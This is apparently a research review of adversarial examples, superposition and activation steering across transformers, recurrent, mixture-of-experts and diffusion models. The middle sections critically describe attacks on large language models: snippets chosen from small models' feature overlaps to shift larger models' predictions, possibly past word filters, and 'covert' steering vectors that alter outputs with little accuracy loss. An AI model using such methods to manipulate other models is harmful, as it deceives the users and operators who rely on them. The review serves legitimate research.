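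The bottleneck is artificial, so Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers without one. They varied weight decay, a common penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. The final representation had 384 dimensions, but 95% of its variation lay in 29 directions with weak weight decay and in only 6 with strong weight decay. The correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training choices can therefore produce the same pattern as a deliberate bottleneck. However, the correlation measures the pattern of an attack, so it is not evidence that weight decay made the networks easier to attack.

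Classifiers trained from different random starting points learned similar overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between their overlaps was 0.99 with a bottleneck of 2 and 0.80 with a bottleneck of 10, and similar-looking classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to be close together. The similarity between runs disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a vision transformer pretrained on millions of other images. That model reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its class directions were evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. According to the theory, attacks should transfer less between such models, at least if they depend on the final layer.

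### Does making a network robust reduce superposition?

If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce its superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Adversarial training, which mixes attacked inputs into the training data, lowered the number of features per dimension. In a direct comparison, a network with ordinary training had about twice as much interference on average as a robust one. Vulnerability also dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

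Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study ResNet18, a real image classifier. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of robust versions of the network more accurately than those of less robust ones, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active SAE features from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. An interference-based attack would activate many features at once, but the experiment does not show that the extra features caused the errors.

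Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread across SAE features. Adversarial training as much as doubled this estimate in networks that sorted images into two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% in networks with ten classes. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. These results contradict the simple rule that fewer features mean more robustness, and are easier to reconcile with Stevinson and colleagues' theory that the arrangement of features matters more than their number. However, both groups' results on real classifiers depend on SAEs, and Shi and colleagues conclude that it remains unresolved how important the mechanism is in deep networks generally.

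### Rival explanations

The best-known alternative explanation is that the weakness comes from the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain "non-robust features", faint patterns that help to predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. To test this, they altered images slightly so that a classifier mistook them for another class, then labelled them as that class. For example, an altered image of a dog might be labelled as a cat. They trained a new classifier on only these images, and it classified unaltered images well. The small changes must therefore have contained information about real cats. On this account, attacks transfer because separately trained models learn the same faint patterns.

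Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain this result if attacks combine patterns from several useful features, but they did not test this. *Toy networks* provide evidence of an attack that non-robust features cannot explain, because the altered input does not predict the target class. When the task is to pick the class with the most evidence, adding evidence for class i never makes another class, k, the right answer, yet it can push the network towards k. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability may have other causes.

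Elimadi (2026) tries to connect the two accounts in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, which reduced superposition. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the permitted attack was several times the size of a weak feature. An attacker could therefore completely overwrite the weak features, so it is not surprising that the network stopped storing them.

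Transfer alone does not show which explanation is correct. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish attacks that use patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one particular network. Their test is whether an attack also affects copies of the network trained from other random starting points. When they randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured attacked images, ordinary attacks still produced the target label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of the attacks designed not to transfer reverted to the original label. This supports a real difference between the two kinds of attack. But if separately trained networks share an interference pattern, an attack that exploits it would also affect the copies, and the test would classify it as using patterns in the data.

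Another explanation concerns the boundary between classes. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir (2021) assumes that natural images occupy a thin surface in the space of possible images. During training, the boundary first moves close to this surface and then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A short step off the surface can then cross the boundary. Stevinson and colleagues regard their theory as compatible with this, because overlapping features help determine which way the boundary faces. They also expect interference-based attacks to leave the surface, since natural images rarely activate features in the combinations an attacker needs. Finding that attacks leave the surface would therefore fit both theories.

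### From image classifiers to language models

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attacker will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and in a network with dimensions to spare, that weakness may not be interference. They conjecture that the mechanism persists in large models, because models with more dimensions also represent more features. However, their experiments used toy networks and image classifiers.

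The theory is also harder to apply to text, because an attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly but can only replace, add or remove whole tokens in a text. The formula gives the best direction to move the numbers that represent the tokens, but there may be no text that moves them that way. Prompt injection also differs from the attacks in these experiments because the hidden instruction can be plain English, and the model may follow it because of what it means.

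*Superposition Without Interference? (2026)* reports that reducing the overlap between features in a language model's activations made interventions on individual features more reliable, but leaves open whether it would also make the model less vulnerable to attack. For attacks to transfer between language models, the theory also requires the models to have similar overlaps between the same features, which researchers have to test in the language models themselves.

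## Do interference patterns found in small models influence larger ones?

Gong and colleagues ran the main test of whether different language models share overlaps between unrelated concepts. They looked for overlapping features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, collected words that activate those features, and put them before prompts for three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In 15 of 24 comparisons, the target concept appeared among the larger model's most likely predictions significantly more often with these words than with random words. The largest gain was about 6 percentage points, much less than words directly related to the target usually produce.

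*Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions* (Gong, Lai and Song, 2025), the first version of the study, tested the snippets on two target concepts in two larger models. The revised version, *Signal in the Noise*, has James Evans as a fourth author and covers eight concepts in three larger models. Gong and colleagues wrote on their ICLR 2026 poster that superposition in large language models is "NOT random".

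### Pairing the features

Gong and colleagues needed pairs of features with high interference (the cosine between their SAE directions) but unrelated meanings. GPT-4o-mini had written a short description of each feature based on texts that activate it. They turned these descriptions into vectors and used the cosine similarity between two vectors to measure how related the features were. In Pythia-70M, for example, they used a feature for surnames to steer towards geographical locations.

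High interference is rare. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% of feature pairs had an interference below 0.1. Pairs with unrelated meanings are much more common. The transfer tests counted a pair as unrelated if its relatedness was below 0.3, which is true of about 67% of all pairs in that layer.

Some of these "unrelated" pairs have a connection that the descriptions miss. Gong and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3, to look for connections in the interfering pairs that Pythia and GPT-2 share. GPT-5-mini found one in 26.8% of the pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 9.5%. Both labeled more than 70% of the pairs unrelated. One connection was based on spelling, with a feature for playing cards overlapping with a feature for economics papers, probably because "Card" is also an economist's surname. Another was based on topic, since texts about prisons often contain statistics.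 The same spellings and topics appear in the training data of every model trained on English text, so overlaps like these could recur in larger models.

### Four interventions and two measures

Gong and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to generate unfinished sentences that a target word could complete, such as "After a long flight, we finally arrived in" for "London". They then tried four ways of making the target concept more likely.

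The simplest method was to add the direction of the interfering feature at one layer, which requires an SAE for the model. Their second method needs no SAE and instead uses gradients, which measure how an activation responds to small changes in the input. They ran a text that activates the interfering feature through the model, found the token that activates it most, and computed a steering vector from that token's gradients. They also tried prepending a text snippet to the input, which needs no access to the model's internals once the snippet is chosen. Finally, they multiplied the activation of a single neuron by a number between 0 and 20, where 0 switches the neuron off.

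They measured the results in two ways. Weighted overlap is the total probability that the model gives to a set of target tokens. Weighted cosine similarity also counts tokens that are similar to the targets. It multiplies the probability of each likely token by the similarity between that token's embedding (its learned vector) and the embedding of the closest target token, then adds up the results.

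Suppose the only target is "Tokyo", and the model gives 30% to "the", 10% to "Paris" and 2% to "Tokyo". If their cosine similarities to "Tokyo" are 0.1, 0.6 and 1, the weighted cosine similarity is 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.11. If an intervention moves 10 percentage points from "the" to "Paris", the weighted cosine similarity rises to 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.16, but the weighted overlap stays at 0.02 because the probability of "Tokyo" hasn't changed.

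Giving credit for near misses can be misleading, because words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings. In one of the paper's examples, the target is expressions of sadness and the prompt is "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly". Steering GPT-2 Small brought "grateful", "blessed" and "excited" into the ten most likely words and made "bad" and "guilty" less likely, which moved the output towards emotion but away from sadness. The steering vector also came from a feature for positive or negative outcomes of events, which is itself related to sadness.

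### Results in the small models

When Gong and colleagues steered with feature directions, more interference generally meant a larger shift towards the target. The shifts were about a hundred times as large in Pythia-70M as in GPT-2 Small. Many of the GPT-2 tests could not have worked, because even steering with the target feature's own direction did nothing. When Gong and colleagues dropped those target features, the gap narrowed to about tenfold.

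With this filter, highly interfering features raised the weighted overlap about a hundredfold in both models and in Gemma-2-2B. This is a relative change, so the absolute change may still be small. For example, a model will still almost never write a word whose probability has risen a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%.

The gradient results fit the explanation less well. In the first version of the study, gradient vectors worked better than feature directions in GPT-2 Small, but in Pythia-70M their effect hardly depended on the level of interference. Gong and colleagues suggest this is because the gradients don't depend on the interference values computed from the SAEs. If so, the success of a gradient vector is weak evidence for interference.

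All these steering effect sizes are best cases. For each sentence, Gong and colleagues tried a range of strengths and recorded the one with the greatest improvement. With feature directions the range ran from −20 to 20, so a push away from the interfering concept could also count as a success. They describe the result as the best that a steering vector can achieve without seriously disrupting the model. In the feature-level snippet tests, they also sometimes trimmed a snippet or added neutral text to see whether the effect grew, and kept the best case. The comparison with low-interference and random baselines is fair only if the baselines had as many attempts to find a best case.

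### Steering the larger models

Gong and colleagues describe their gradient steering of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a black-box intervention because it doesn't require an SAE for Llama. It is white-box in the usual sense, since they compute gradients inside Llama and edit its activations. They use the small models only to choose the interfering concepts and compute a new steering vector in Llama, so this is a form of method transfer.

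The effects could be large. A vector derived from texts about statistics and performance metrics raised the probability of "Paul" by 26 percentage points after the prompt "Nobody expected the mysterious package to be from". In the first version, vectors built from the top five texts for a single interfering feature brought relevant words into the top ten in more than 95% of attempts.

Finding a highly effective vector took about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and the search used Llama itself. An equally long search through random texts might also find vectors that work, so the 95% doesn't by itself show that the small models' interference patterns helped.

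To check for damage to the model, Gong and colleagues took 174 vectors that steer Llama towards locations and tested them on 500 questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday passages continue. They cut the steering strength to a quarter because they expected the original strength to impair the model substantially. Even at the reduced strength, 149 vectors lowered accuracy and 25 raised it. If the vectors had no effect on accuracy, roughly equal numbers should have raised and lowered it. The average loss was 2.77%, from a starting accuracy of 77.2%.

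Gong and colleagues call the intervention covert because some vectors changed the predictions while reducing accuracy by less than 1%. One of these vectors made "Paris" one of the most likely words for the location of a small café, with a probability of 13%. These examples show that covert steering is possible with selected vectors. The typical vector reduced accuracy more, and the loss was probably even larger at the strengths used for the headline results.

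### Snippets in the larger models

The snippet test is the only one that someone could run without access to the larger model's internals. It covered locations, science, numbers, people, animals, emotions, colours and times. For each concept, DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 400 to 800 unfinished sentences.

To choose the snippets, Gong and colleagues sorted the small models' vocabularies by interference. A word was "high-interference" if it strongly activated a feature whose interference with the target was above 0.5, and "low-interference" if that feature's interference was between 0.2 and 0.5. The remaining words formed the random set. Most words activate many features, so the high- and low-interference sets overlapped heavily. For locations in Pythia-70M, 9,535 of the 10,185 high-interference words were also in the low-interference set. Removing them from both sets left 650 high-interference words.

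An attempt succeeded if words for the target concept moved into the model's 30 most likely predictions. Results were best for locations, science and numbers, where high-interference words succeeded significantly more often than random ones in eight of nine tests on the larger models. The largest difference was for science in Llama-3.1-70B, where high-interference words succeeded 48.22% of the time and random words 42.24%.

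The other five concepts gave weaker results. The table shows the advantage of high-interference words over random words in percentage points, with a dagger (†) marking significant gains. The last column gives the gain in Llama-3.1-70B from words that directly express the target concept, such as animal names.

| Target | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B | Directly related words, Llama-3.1-70B |
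|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −3.3 | +2.3† | +2.3† | +0.3 | +2.3† | +26.7† |
| Animals | −1.3 | −3.4 | +1.9† | +2.6† | +1.4† | +17.9† |
| Emotions | +5.5† | +3.1† | −1.4 | +0.4 | +4.5† | +11.1† |
| Colours | −3.9 | −1.4 | +1.0 | −2.1 | +0.6 | +58.4† |
| Times | +4.0† | +10.1† | −0.4 | +1.5† | −0.8 | +40.6† |

Naming colours is a far more effective way to make a model mention a colour than exploiting interference. An attacker might still prefer interference if a filter would catch the obvious words. But they would gain little, because a word among the 30 most likely predictions can still have a very low probability. In the paper's example for Llama-3.1-8B, a snippet raised the probability of "Paris" by 1.1 percentage points.

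Prepending directly related words does not always help. In Gemma-2-9B, prepending animal names lowered the success rate for animals from 38.5% to 26.1%. The names may make the model less likely to repeat a list, or less likely to continue a topic that appears finished. Either way, prepended words can change predictions for reasons unrelated to overlapping features.

The first version of the study reported larger gains for locations, 7 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 11 in Gemma-2-9B. It counted only the ten most likely predictions and used a different selection of words, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. In that version, for locations, low-interference words did no better than random words in the larger models, as expected if only strong interference matters.

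### Is chance a plausible explanation?

Gong and colleagues do not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. With 24 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if the snippets had no effect. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 24 ≈ 0.002. Eleven of the 15 significant results have p-values below 0.001 and pass, while at least three of the other four fail. These figures make chance an unlikely explanation for the overall result.

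The p-values may be too small, however. For people in Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates were 19.20% and 16.86%. In a simple comparison of two independent groups, this difference would need about 5,800 attempts per group to reach p < 0.001. There were at most about 800 sentences, so the test probably used each sentence many times. The first version did so, with 100 random draws of words per prompt. Treating repeated attempts on one sentence as independent exaggerates the evidence. A better analysis would compare the average success rates for each sentence, or fit a model that allows for differences between sentences and between words.

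Oddly, the 3.4-point fall for animals in GPT-2 Small is also not marked as significant, while several smaller gains are. If some of the unmarked falls are real, the effect of high-interference words is less consistent than a count of significant gains suggests.

### Did interference cause the gains?

Some snippets worked in the larger models but not in the small models they came from, which is not what one would expect if the effects transferred. For animals, high-interference words did worse than random ones in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, but significantly better in all three larger models. Number words had no significant effect in either small model, although they were among the most successful in the larger ones. At least five of the 15 significant results therefore concern concepts for which the snippets failed in both small models. The reverse happened with times, where a gain of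 10 points in GPT-2 Small disappeared in both Llama models.

Perhaps the features do overlap in the small models, but these models predict too poorly for the snippets to show it. More simply, the chosen words may differ from the random ones in some other way. The random set consists of words that did not strongly activate any of the interfering features, so it may contain more rare words and fragments. Capitalisation could also matter, because a list of surnames may make any proper noun more likely, including a city. Researchers could test this by matching the sets for word frequency, capitalisation and part of speech.

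In their feature-level tests, Gong and colleagues avoided random words as a baseline because such words might activate a feature for random text or spelling errors, whose interference with the target is unknown. They instead used snippets from features with an interference below 0.1. The same objection applies to the random words in the transfer test.

Low-interference words are a better comparison, and some of the gains nearly disappear when measured against them. For people in Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 19.20% with high-interference words and 19.08% with low-interference ones. For times in Gemma-2-9B, low-interference words did slightly better. The results for emotions in Llama-3.1-70B fit the theory more closely, with success rates of 44.90% for high-interference words, 40.63% for low-interference words and 40.40% for random words.

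It is also unclear whether the test concerns shared interference. According to the appendix of the revised version, the snippets for the larger models came from the union of the two small models' word sets, so a word needed high interference in only one of them, but the note under the results refers to a shared set. The first version used the intersection, which was 193 location words that interfered in both models. The intersection is better for testing whether a pattern common to two models extends to a third.

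A more direct test would measure the overlap between the same features in a larger model. Gong and colleagues list a few feature pairs that seem to recur, including one for numerical values and emotional states that they report in Pythia-70M, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. But they started from the snippets that worked best, and for the larger models they estimated the locations by comparing activations with those on neutral prompts instead of using SAEs. Wu and colleagues had SAE features for Gemma-2-9B in AxBench, which could be used to check whether pairs with high interference in the small models also have higher cosine similarities in Gemma than other pairs with similar meanings.

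Gong and colleagues acknowledge that SAE features are unstable, and that they measured only immediate next-word predictions and "coarse transfer" to larger models. They repeated part of the analysis with feature descriptions written by DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o-mini, and the pattern held in the one layer they tested. They also note that they used only one interfering feature in one layer at a time, so a combination might have a stronger effect. They released their code but withheld the catalogue of shared directions to make misuse harder.

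The results support the claim that words chosen with the help of small models can slightly shift the predictions of much larger models from other companies, but they don't establish that shared interference is the cause.

### How polysemantic are neurons?

Gong and colleagues also asked whether polysemantic neurons are more vulnerable than others. They grouped SAE features with similar meanings and counted how many groups were strongly connected to each neuron. In an average layer, fewer than 5% of neurons were polysemantic by this measure. A few "super-neurons" had more than 500 connections.

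Changing the more polysemantic neurons generally had a greater effect on the output. But when Gong and colleagues switched off super-neurons, the effect was smaller than when they switched off neurons with fewer connections. Amplifying super-neurons had a very large effect.

Part of this asymmetry comes from the experimental design. If a neuron has an activation of 2, switching it off changes the activation by 2, while multiplying it by 20 changes it by 38. Multiplication also changes neurons with large activations more, and those may be the neurons that connect to the most features. Changing every neuron by the same amount could separate the two explanations. The arithmetic does not explain why switching off super-neurons mattered so little.

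Late in 2026, several researchers challenged the idea that neurons are generally polysemantic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

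In Cammarata's view, neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts have usually grown from one concept into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains the sequence "iy". Someone who looked only at the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Judged by their outputs in this way, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

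A neuron's output is its activation multiplied by a fixed vector, so amplifying a neuron steers the model with that vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that such vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. A large effect from amplifying one neuron is therefore not evidence that the neuron is polysemantic.

Work measuring how many neurons matter at once also supports these findings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts Qwen model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons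 had one role or one dominant role, but they accept that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

How far this extends to other models is less certain. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, writes that nobody outside the companies that build closed models knows whether the techniques apply to their unpublished architectures, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

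These results do not directly contradict the counts by Gong and colleagues, because "neuron" refers to different things. The 2026 studies examine units inside the MLP, the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately. Gong and colleagues count coordinates of the vectors on which their SAEs were trained, which have as many dimensions as the residual stream. Many MLP neurons write to each of those coordinates, so a coordinate can be polysemantic even if every neuron that writes to it is monosemantic.

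For the same reason, clean neurons don't rule out interference. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or nearly 460,000 in total, and all of them write to the same 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. A neuron that only adds "John" can still shift the readout of an unrelated concept if its output direction overlaps with the direction used to read that concept.

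## Does the same steering method work across model families and architectures?

Steering methods that work in one model often have little effect in another, even when researchers refit them. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025), the widest test so far, evaluated three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. All of the models are autoregressive transformers, so the test only compares models within one broad architecture.

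### Three methods in 36 transformers

The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It is based on the assumption that factual knowledge enters a prediction gradually, in the later layers. DoLa converts the activation at an earlier layer into next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there, and favours tokens whose probability has grown by the largest factor by the final layer. Suppose the earlier layer gives a wrong answer 40% and the right answer 5%, and the final layer gives them 40% and 35%. The wrong answer's probability hasn't changed and the right answer's has grown sevenfold, so DoLa chooses the right answer. DoLa isn't strictly activation steering, because it changes only the final scores.

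With the best settings for each model, DoLa raised accuracy in two of ten models on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. It left accuracy unchanged in five and lowered it in three. Llama 1 7B, from the family that DoLa's developers had used, improved from 26% to 32%, while Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. Pythia 6.9B, the other model that improved, lost 3 points on a second test of factual accuracy.

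Part of DoLa's original success came from a scoring error. Its developers added up raw scores over all the tokens in an answer. Da Silva and colleagues found these scores were always positive, so adding them favoured long answers, and the correct answer was sometimes the longest. The developers reported that DoLa raised Llama 1 7B's score from 0.41 to 0.64 on a version of TruthfulQA that allows several correct answers. With correct scoring, it rose to 0.52.

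DoLa's assumption also seems to be wrong for most models. Right and wrong answers both had low probabilities until a late layer, where they rose together. The earlier layers therefore contained little information that could tell them apart.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, do edit activations. Both are meant to replace the examples in a prompt, such as ten pairs like "hot, cold" and "big, small" from which a model can work out that it should produce antonyms. To build a function vector, researchers look for attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer) that restore correct answers when the examples are scrambled. They sum the average outputs of these heads and add the result to one layer's activation on a prompt without examples. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer, copied from a prompt with examples, and it replaces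 the activation on a prompt without examples.

Da Silva and colleagues tested steering on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows the percentage of model–task combinations in which steering recovered a given share of the five-example accuracy.

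| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Tuning made a large difference to function vectors. The search covered eight head counts and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model. The table counts only the best one, so the tuned results are optimistic. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations did not reach half the accuracy of a prompt with five examples.

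Function vectors are based on the assumption that a few attention heads carry most of the information about a task. This was true of GPT-J, one of the models in the original work, where two of 448 heads were almost enough for naming capital cities. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no useful effect on the same task until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. With the GPT-J settings, the method would have appeared not to work on Mistral.

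Da Silva and colleagues looked for an architectural explanation by comparing numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, types of attention and several other properties, but found no pattern. Function vectors worked better on average in models with further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, while task vectors worked worse. The models also differed in their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate any single cause.

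### Matching the strength to the family

Some of the differences between families may just be differences in activation length. A small study posted on an online forum found that activation length grew with depth in Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, but at different rates. The author therefore set the steering strength at each layer in proportion to that layer's average activation length, and steered one instruction-tuned model from each family towards refusing harmful requests. All four became safer, with Qwen's safety score rising from 89.6% to 97.3%, but all four broke down at three times that strength.

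This would be expected if a common relative strength suits different families. But the study covered one behaviour and one model per family, and it did not include random directions. Gemma's safety score was already 98.9% before steering, so it could hardly improve. In December 2026, researchers also found that an intervention on refusal transferred to four families of open-weight models.

### State-space and other recurrent models

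*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to extend steering beyond transformers. It tested Mamba and RWKV, both recurrent architectures with a fixed-size state. The researchers added difference-of-means vectors to the residual stream and measured the change in the probability of the desired answer to two-way multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and hallucination.

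One study compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM 3B, a transformer pretrained on the same collection of text, after giving both models the same chat training. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and had almost no effect on sycophancy in either. The study also compared two larger models, RWKV 7B and Llama 2 7B. For some behaviours, the effects were smaller in RWKV but more regular, since Llama's response did not always grow with steering strength. All these results are for the layer where steering had the largest effect.

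Paulo and colleagues also computed difference-of-means vectors for the recurrent state. Adding one such vector to RWKV's state just before its reply made the model tell a story in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either one, but smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. This may be because a change to the residual stream already affects the state.

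Later work suggests that comparisons between architectures depend heavily on the exact form of the edit. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, made the same edits in a transformer, three generations of Mamba, and Nemotron 3.5, which combines Mamba layers with attention and mixture-of-experts layers. For each word, they estimated the direction in the activations that most increases the word's score later in the network. They then tried to replace one word with another, such as "Canada" with "Brazil" when the model was about to name a country. An edit succeeded if the new word was among the five most likely next tokens.

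The first edit, coordinate exchange, swaps the amounts of the old word, "Canada", and the new word, "Brazil", in the activation. If the activation contains 3 units of "Canada" and 1 of "Brazil", it will contain 1 and 3 afterwards. But if it starts with 1 and 3, the swap reduces "Brazil" from 3 to 1. The second edit, sign-guarded steering, always pushes the activation from the old word towards the new one. When the two directions are perpendicular, both examples end with 0 units of "Canada" and 4 of "Brazil".

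| Model | Coordinate exchange | Sign-guarded steering |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B (transformer) | 61% | 75% |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 19% | 96% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 34% | 99% |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 28% | 93% |
| Nemotron 3.5 (hybrid) | 21% | 100% |

The transformer was the easiest model to steer with the first edit and the hardest with the second, so testing only one form of edit could give the wrong impression. Wang and Reid did not match the sizes of the two edits, and they edited both the residual stream and the state in the recurrent models, while Pythia has only a residual stream. They also warn that the models differ in training, size and ability. The table therefore does not show that Mamba is easier to steer than a transformer.

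Steering could succeed more often on this test without enabling the models to use the new concept. When the edit replaced Einstein with Newton, the right answer to a question about the first name was "Isaac", but sign-guarded steering often produced "Newton". In Mamba-3, steering the state alone gave the right answer to 16 of 90 such questions, while steering the state and residual stream together gave the right answer to none.

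Some work on state-space models uses "steering" for a different kind of intervention. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for a layer that seemed to restrict the flow of information and multiplied selected activations there by 2 or 5, rather than adding a concept. They chose the multipliers using general text, then measured accuracy on six benchmarks for reading, reasoning and following instructions. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models.

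However, the figures for the main model are hard to reconcile. The paper gives an average gain of 23.32% for Mamba but says the largest gain was 17.5%, on an instruction-following test. In a separate comparison on the same test, steering the chosen activations left accuracy unchanged at 72.5%. The study also defined success as better general performance, so it offers little evidence about whether steering can move a state-space model towards a particular concept.

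### Mixture-of-experts models

*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters that steering can change which experts the router chooses. It applied four existing steering methods to Mixtral while making the router choose the same experts as it would without steering. The average success rate was 51.8%, compared with 9.5% when steering could change the routing.

Zhang and colleagues then designed a method that avoids the problem. The router multiplies the activation by a matrix R to give each expert a score, so adding a steering vector v changes the scores by Rv. The method removes the part of v that affects the scores, leaving a vector that R maps to zero. For example, if activations had three numbers and the router used only the first two, a steering vector of (1, 0, 2) would become (0, 0, 2). Mixtral has eight experts in each layer, so its router can depend on at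 most eight of the thousands of directions in an activation, and most remain available for steering.

This protects the routing only at the layer where the edit takes place. Later layers transform the altered activation, and their routers may still choose different experts. Zhang and colleagues therefore undo the effect of steering on the part of the activation that the router uses at selected later layers.

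In tests on six models, with layers and strengths chosen separately for each, the method raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.0% to 58.6%. On CounterFact, which tests whether a model accepts a changed fact in place of the original, the success rate rose from 16.8% to 96.3%.

Ordinary steering may not need this protection. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that ordinary steering still worked on refusal in three models despite routing. One of them was Mixtral, so differences between models don't fully explain the conflict with *RARE*. Routing may interfere only with some steering vectors, layers or strengths.

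Another approach is to steer the router. In *MASCing*, te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a model's behaviour from its routing scores, and used it to choose which experts' scores to raise or lower. They fitted a separate set of adjustments for each of seven models. Adjustments meant to stop the models from giving personal opinions on political questions raised the share of such questions on which they took no side from 31.8% to 75.4%, and changed the share of other questions they declined by at most 4.5%. Adjustments meant to defend against jailbreaks spread over several messages raised the average defence success rate from 52.5% to 83.9%.

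Methods that choose experts directly are hard to compare across models because models differ in how they use experts. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) switches individual experts on or off in four models. Each layer of GPT-OSS-120B uses four experts per token, while Gemma 4 26B uses eight. Forcing one expert on therefore fills a quarter of each token's expert slots in GPT-OSS but an eighth in Gemma. Qwen3.6 35B also has a shared expert that processes every token, and the method leaves this expert unchanged.

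### Diffusion language models

*Steering Without Breaking* compares one steering method across four diffusion models. The task was to make text more positive, more about sport, or more formal or informal. The paper measured success by automatic classifiers' average confidence that the text had the desired property. It also measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. Lower perplexity usually means more natural text.

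The table compares difference-of-means steering, applied at every denoising step, with a method that edits SAE features mainly while the property is forming. For each method, the paper reports the best of 20 strengths.

| Model | Confidence, unsteered | Difference of means | Timed SAE steering | Perplexity, unsteered | Difference of means | Timed SAE steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM (124M) | 34.2% | 69.9% | 89.1% | 46.0 | 309.3 | 59.7 |
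| SEDD (124M) | 33.4% | 97.1% | 89.1% | 48.1 | 73.3 | 48.9 |
| LLaDA (8B) | 35.1% | 52.8% | 84.8% | 7.1 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| DREAM (7B) | 30.8% | 95.5% | 98.8% | 8.6 | 12.2 | 20.8 |

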